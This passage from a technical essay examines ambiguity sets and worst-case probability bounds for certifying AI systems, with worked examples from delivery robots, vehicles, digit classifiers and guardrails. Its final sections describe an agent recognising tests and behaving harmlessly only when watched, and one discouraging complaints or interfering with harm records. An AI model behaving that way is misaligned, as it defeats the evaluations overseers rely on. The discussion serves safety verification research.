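A generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values beyond a high threshold, allows the tail to bend. Birghila and colleagues describe a less restrictive approach by Lam and Mottet, who assume only that the density is convex in the tail and take the worst case over all such tails. Either method can reduce the error from choosing the wrong curve. To trust the result, the engineer would need many more near misses, a fit that stays stable as she changes the threshold, and an argument that contacts have the same causes as near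 misses. None of these checks would reveal a failure to detect people if that failure produced no near misses.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using the highest score so far as a warning of how close the system is to failure. The robot's manufacturer could start with a few machines, update the forecast from their margins, and expand the fleet only while the forecast stays low. Using deployment data would reduce distribution shift, but the first dangerous episode of a new kind could still occur without warning.

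## What these bounds have certified in AI systems

An ambiguity set works well for the delivery robot because the engineer can measure, in metres, how close the robot comes to harm. Researchers have applied similar bounds to simulated vehicles and small neural networks, where a distance or a score measures how close the system is to harm. An AI agent that writes software or gives medical advice has no such measure, so certifying it starts with a model of how its actions lead to harm.

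### A world model with several answers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI supply a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically what can happen after each action. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

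An ambiguity set belongs in the world model. In the formal definition, the world model takes a state s and an action a and returns a set m(s, a) of probability distributions over what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this can be a credal set. If the system's policy π chooses an action from the current state, the verifier can work backwards from the end of the task. With t steps left, the upper probability of harm from a safe state s is

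$$\bar h_t(s)=\max_{P\in m(s,\pi(s))}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\bar h_{t-1}(S')\big],$$

where S′ is the next state, the value is 1 in any harmful state, and it is 0 in a safe state with no steps left.

This calculation lets the worst distribution change from step to step. Suppose harm occurs at the two delivery sites when a person passes close on one trip and steps into the robot's path on the next. The probability is 0.09 × 0.01, or 0.09%, at site A and 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%, at site B. The recursion uses site A for the first trip and site B for the second, which gives 0.09 × 0.03, or 0.27%. That figure is correct if the robot may change sites between trips. If it stays at one site, the worst case is 0.09%, so the recursion overstates it by a factor of three.

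Guarantees weaken as tasks get longer. In a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.1%, the guarantee over a thousand steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000.

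Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. In another of their examples, an autonomous car drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. We can be 63% confident of that, and 95% confidence would require three million miles without an intervention. They add that the inference could fail if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

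To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, they reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies are sound, though neither establishes how large the ambiguity set should be. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, somebody must be able to model its world accurately. This is less convincing, because an AI could predict the world well enough to cause harm without giving people a model they can check.

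One proposal for modelling human behaviour is to list what each person might do without assigning probabilities. For example, a verifier could check a delivery robot against every pedestrian who walks at up to 2 metres per second. The result would hold for any mix of these pedestrians, but it would not cover someone who ran faster than that.

### Weighing theories by the evidence

An ambiguity set treats all its members alike. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead use data to decide which theories of the world to consider. They propose a guardrail that bounds the probability of harm from each action an AI plans to take and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

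Each theory predicts both the observations and the probability of harm. By Bayes' rule, its posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. If the observations are independent, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and reports that theory's harm prediction. This product is at least as large as the true theory's, so once the true theory has the largest posterior weight, the reported harm must be at least the true harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that this eventually happens, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

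When observations depend on each other, the bound relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The guardrail shortlists every theory that has at least a fraction a of the combined posterior weight of itself and all likelier theories. If a is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm prediction on the shortlist is then a valid bound. The shortlist is an ambiguity set, and this bound is its upper probability of harm. The fraction a plays the role of the radius, though lowering a enlarges the set.

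Suppose the robot's engineer considers 100 theories, with contact rates of 0.01%, 0.02% and so on up to 1%, and gives them equal prior weight. After her thousand clean episodes, with δ = 5%, the rules give very different figures:

| Rule | Reported probability of contact |
|---|---|
| Average over theories, weighted by the posterior | 0.10% |
| Theory with the largest product of weight and harm | 0.10% |
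| Highest prediction on the shortlist | 0.53% |
| Largest product, divided by δ times the prior weight | 7.7% |

The last row is a simpler bound that also holds for dependent data, and it can exceed 100%. The second row shows the danger of relying on a theorem that applies only once there is enough data. A robot with a contact rate of 0.2% completes a clean campaign about 13% of the time, and the rule would then report half its true rate. The shortlist gives a higher figure than the 0.30% from counting, but its guarantee covers every moment of the campaign at once, so the engineer could stop testing whenever she liked.

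A set-valued world model requires the real distribution to lie in the set at every step, but it does not require weights. The Bayesian guardrail requires the true theory to be on a countable list with a positive prior weight, and the engineer must know a lower limit on that weight to choose *a*. If the true theory is not on the list and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to the true one in KL divergence. Those theories may predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about harm.

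Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent made up to 25 choices and learned about a hidden string of ten bits that determined the average payouts. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold, so profitable arms tended to be dangerous. The shortlist guardrail blocked almost everything when a was small, allowed frequent explosions when a was large, and did about as well as the plain posterior average for intermediate values.

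The experiment also shows that a bound's good overall record can be misleading. With a large *a*, the guardrail still overestimated the harm of most actions, but this was due to the safer ones. When the true explosion probability was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it. Since there were 1,024 equally weighted strings, a 95% guarantee would need *a* to be below 0.005%. Even a guardrail using the true probabilities had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk would lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

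The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of error. It proposes training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. Under stated assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way. The paper measures safety against the posterior, so it does not cover harms that the data give no reason to expect. An ambiguity set is meant for such gaps in the data, but its bound assumes that the software computing it is reliable.

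### A safety filter for vehicles

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, apply an ambiguity set to a vehicle as it moves. A main controller drives fast, while a slower backup controller takes the vehicle to a region where it can stay safe. The filter looks for the latest time at which the backup could take over:

1. For each candidate time, it simulates many runs with random disturbances drawn from a nominal distribution.
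2. It counts a run as a failure if the safety margin falls to L times the radius or less, where L is the most the margin can change per unit of disturbance.
3. It converts the count into an upper confidence bound, after dividing the error level among the candidate times.
4. It chooses the latest time whose bound is low enough.

The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of order ∞, so no disturbance differs from its nominal counterpart by more than the radius. If a run fails under the true disturbances, its nominal counterpart has a margin of at most L times the radius, so the second step counts it. The filter therefore covers every distribution in the set but requires simulating only the nominal one.

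Suppose the harm level is 10% and the backup may fail to keep the vehicle safe 5% of the time. The journey to the safe region can then fail up to 5.3% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. With 1,000 simulated runs for each of 50 candidate times and a total error level of 10%, a candidate with no failures gets an upper bound of 0.61% on its failure probability. This is well below 5.3%, so the filter can also accept candidates with some failures.

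The theorem assumes a known radius. In the first experiment, with a simple car that could not stop, Cherenson and colleagues met this assumption by moving every sampled disturbance by exactly the radius to create the nominal distribution. Across several settings of 100 trials each, the filter's choice met the harm level in 94% to 100% of trials, above the required 90%.

The results for whole trips are less reassuring. From 25 starting positions, with the radius fixed at 0.01, the share of trips that were unsafe or had no feasible solution was above the harm level every time:

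| Harm level for each decision | Failed trips |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 88% |

With so few trips, the first three differences could be due to chance. A second batch at the 5% level, with the same radius, had 8% failures, compared with 12% in the first. The result in the last row is much too far from 50% to be due to chance. It does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers one decision at a time and the filter makes a new decision at every time step. Cherenson and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty compounds and suggest shrinking the harm and error levels over time, which would make the filter more cautious. At the 1% level, the car already used its backup constantly and never reached its goal.

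In a comparison with four other controllers, the filter kept 24 of 25 trips safe, and none of the others kept more than seven safe. For two of the others, solver failures were counted as unsafe trips. With one failure in 25 trips, the 95% upper confidence bound on the filter's true failure rate is 17.6%.

Cherenson and colleagues then simulated a racing car on half a lap of the Barcelona circuit and an F-16 in a narrow canyon, with 50 trials for each setting:

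| Vehicle and disturbances | Harm level for each decision | Failures without the filter | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, Gaussian noise | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Racing car, errors taken from recorded laps | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| F-16, turbulence and model error | 5% | 60% | 12% |

The filter clearly helped in the last two rows and reduced average speed by only 2% to 3%. But these failure rates are not certified. Cherenson and colleagues designed both backup controllers by hand without verifying them, so the guarantee of lasting safety doesn't apply. They chose radii of 0.25 for the car with recorded errors and 1.0 for the jet, and give no derivation for either. For the car, they estimated L as 2 from 100 recorded laps, so the filter treated any simulated run that came within half a metre of the track's edge as a failure.

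### Neural networks and reachable sets

Kishida certifies a neural network's calculations for every input distribution with a given mean and covariance, whereas a vehicle filter can treat the network as a black box and simulate it. Kishida's method describes each neuron with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. A certain quantity at the network's output must stay at or below 0. The method looks for a combination of the inequalities that guarantees this quantity never exceeds a similar quantity at the input. If the input quantity has a worst-case CVaR of at most 0, so does the output quantity.

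Finding the combination requires solving a semidefinite program whose matrices have one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one extra row. For a network that reads 64-pixel images of handwritten digits and has 32 hidden neurons, the matrices have 97 rows. A network with a million neurons would need matrices with about a trillion entries, so the method in this form is limited to small networks.

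Kishida tested this digit classifier, which had 98% accuracy, on random inputs with the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. The tail fraction was 20%. The margin is the network's score for 6 minus its highest score for any other digit:

| Input distribution | Classified correctly | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 6.45 |
| Normal | 100% | 4.28 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 3.87 |
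| Student's t | 94.3% | −0.09 |

A Student's t distribution with the same mean and covariance belongs to the moment set despite its heavy tails, so a bound on the average margin over that set should have ruled out the negative figure. One possible explanation is that the certified condition uses a quadratic function of the score differences, not the margin itself. Another is that the covariance of heavy-tailed samples can differ from the intended one. In either case, the certificate does not directly bound misclassification.

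The example has no radius because it takes the mean and covariance as exact. A covariance matrix for 64 pixels has 2,080 separate entries, but a dataset of 1,797 digits contains only about 180 sixes, so an engineer would need a correction for sampling error like the one Delage and Ye proposed. Even then, a tail fraction of 20% is far too large for most safety-critical uses, because a CVaR condition at that level allows the limit to be broken up to 20% of the time.

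A third application bounds where a system can go. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, fit a region to recorded trajectories without knowing the rules that produced them. Their optimization program keeps the region small but penalizes each trajectory it leaves out. A higher penalty gives a larger region that more future trajectories will stay inside. If the region contains no obstacles, any trajectory that stays inside it is safe.

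They also protect the region against perturbations by letting every recorded trajectory move by up to a distance R and using the program to try to keep all the moved versions inside. The guarantee depends mainly on how many of the N recorded trajectories can touch or cross the boundary after such a move. It assumes independent trajectories, a convex program with a unique solution, and zero probability of landing exactly on the boundary.

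Suppose the delivery robot's engineer records 1,000 routes, and 10 of them can touch or leave the region if moved by 0.1 metres. Solving the equations at 95% confidence gives a probability of between about 0.3% and 2.3% that a new route leaves the region when moved by up to 0.1 metres.

Pantazis and Chong extend the guarantee to deployment distributions in a Wasserstein ball around the original one. The two-step argument for the hospital gives a simple bound of this type. If v bounds the probability that a move of R takes a trajectory outside, and the average shift is at most ε, then

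$$\Pr(\text{leaves the region in deployment})\;\le\;v+\frac{\varepsilon}{R}.$$

For the robot, an average shift of 1 millimetre adds one percentage point, bringing the bound to 3.3%. The engineer must still justify the 1-millimetre figure. She chose R before running the program, and a larger R shrinks the last term but enlarges the region.

### Training is not certification

Developers can also use an ambiguity set to train a model. For example, a developer training a language model on pairs of answers ranked by people could minimize the worst expected loss over distributions near that of the collected pairs. This might make the model less sensitive to an unrepresentative sample of raters or requests, but it does not bound the probability of harm, even if the worst-case loss becomes very small.

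The loss measures disagreement with the raters' rankings, and raters can prefer a harmful answer. The set is also centred on the training data, so a KL(Q‖centre) set excludes any distribution that includes kinds of requests missing from the pairs. The developer would usually choose the radius that gives the best model, whether or not the resulting set contains the deployment distribution.

Robust training greatly improved the classifier of online comments, but the classifier was still little better than guessing in its worst group. A developer who trains a model this way has to certify it on fresh data.

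### What is harder for general-purpose agents

In the vehicle experiments, the safety margin was a distance, and disturbances of similar size had similar effects. Text has no comparable scale. An instruction to delete the test database differs by one word from an instruction to delete the live one, while two harmless paraphrases may have no words in common. If the ground metric counts changed words and every test instruction is one word away from a harmful one, a radius of 0.01 words gives an upper probability of harm of at least 1%, however good the test record is.

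A metric based on a language model's internal representation of text might place the paraphrases close together, but it could also place "test database" close to "live database", because people use the two phrases in similar sentences. The safety filter's constant L has the same problem. If one changed word can turn a safe action into a disaster, L is enormous, and the filter would count nearly every simulated run as a failure. A developer can avoid the metric by using total variation, but the harm bound is then at least the full radius.

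Test episodes for agents are also unlikely to be independent. Many tasks may come from one template or run on the same simulated website, so a thousand tasks built from 20 templates could contain little more information about a rare failure than 20 tasks. Episodes also depend on each other if the agent keeps a memory between tasks. The engineer's remedy of counting days instead of episodes would work here by counting templates instead of tasks, and 20 templates without a failure give a 95% bound of 14%.

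The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a deceptive system could look for features that occur only in tests, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of its tests and is always harmless in those. A thousand independent episodes without harm then limit its harm rate when it doesn't recognize a test to 3.0%, rather than the 0.30% that would apply if recognizing tests made no difference. If it recognizes every test, the episodes give no bound for deployment. To know which of these cases applies, a developer would need to know the share of tests the agent recognizes, which can't be determined from a clean record.

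The harm event is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition as a starting point. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and another available action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an agent deletes a file, which scores 0.4 for the file's owner on a scale from 0 to 1, when keeping it would have scored 0.8. The deletion is harmful if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.3. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that the default depends on context, so somebody must choose it for each situation, and the certified probability depends on that choice.

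A simpler definition of harm can fail in other ways. If a developer counts only complaints as harm, an agent that discourages complaints looks safer. Bengio and colleagues consider an extreme version in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. The data fit both theories equally well until somebody interferes with the recording. If the parameter a is small enough, the shortlist keeps both theories, so the guardrail can block a first attempt at interference, provided that the attempt is harmful under the first theory. An ambiguity set could likewise include distributions in which the records are false, but the developer would have to think of this before building the set.

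An agent's surroundings also respond to it, so its ambiguity set has to depend on its behaviour. This is harder than setting a radius for each speed of a robot. People may give a reliable agent more authority and check its work less, and attackers will search for inputs on which it fails. An attacker who finds one such input can use it every time, even if it was rare in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before it is verified again, and watching for signs that the world model is wrong. They add that switching off the system isn't always safe, since a car on a motorway can't go without a controller. The car needs a trustworthy backup, and the backup was the unverified part of the racing-car and F-16 experiments.

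These obstacles are smaller when an agent acts through a narrow interface. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is clearer than "the camera software recognizes every object correctly". They also suggest modest early targets, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Similarly, a company could let an agent make payments only through software that enforces a limit of £500 a day. Its direct loss from those payments would be at most £500 a day under every distribution, so the company would not need to justify a radius for the ambiguity set.

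Within that limit, the company could record payments in pounds and use the same methods as the robot's engineer to bound the average loss. The approach fails if the agent can also send emails or change the payment software. The company would then need a separate limit or set for each route, and the certificate would not cover any route that nobody had listed.
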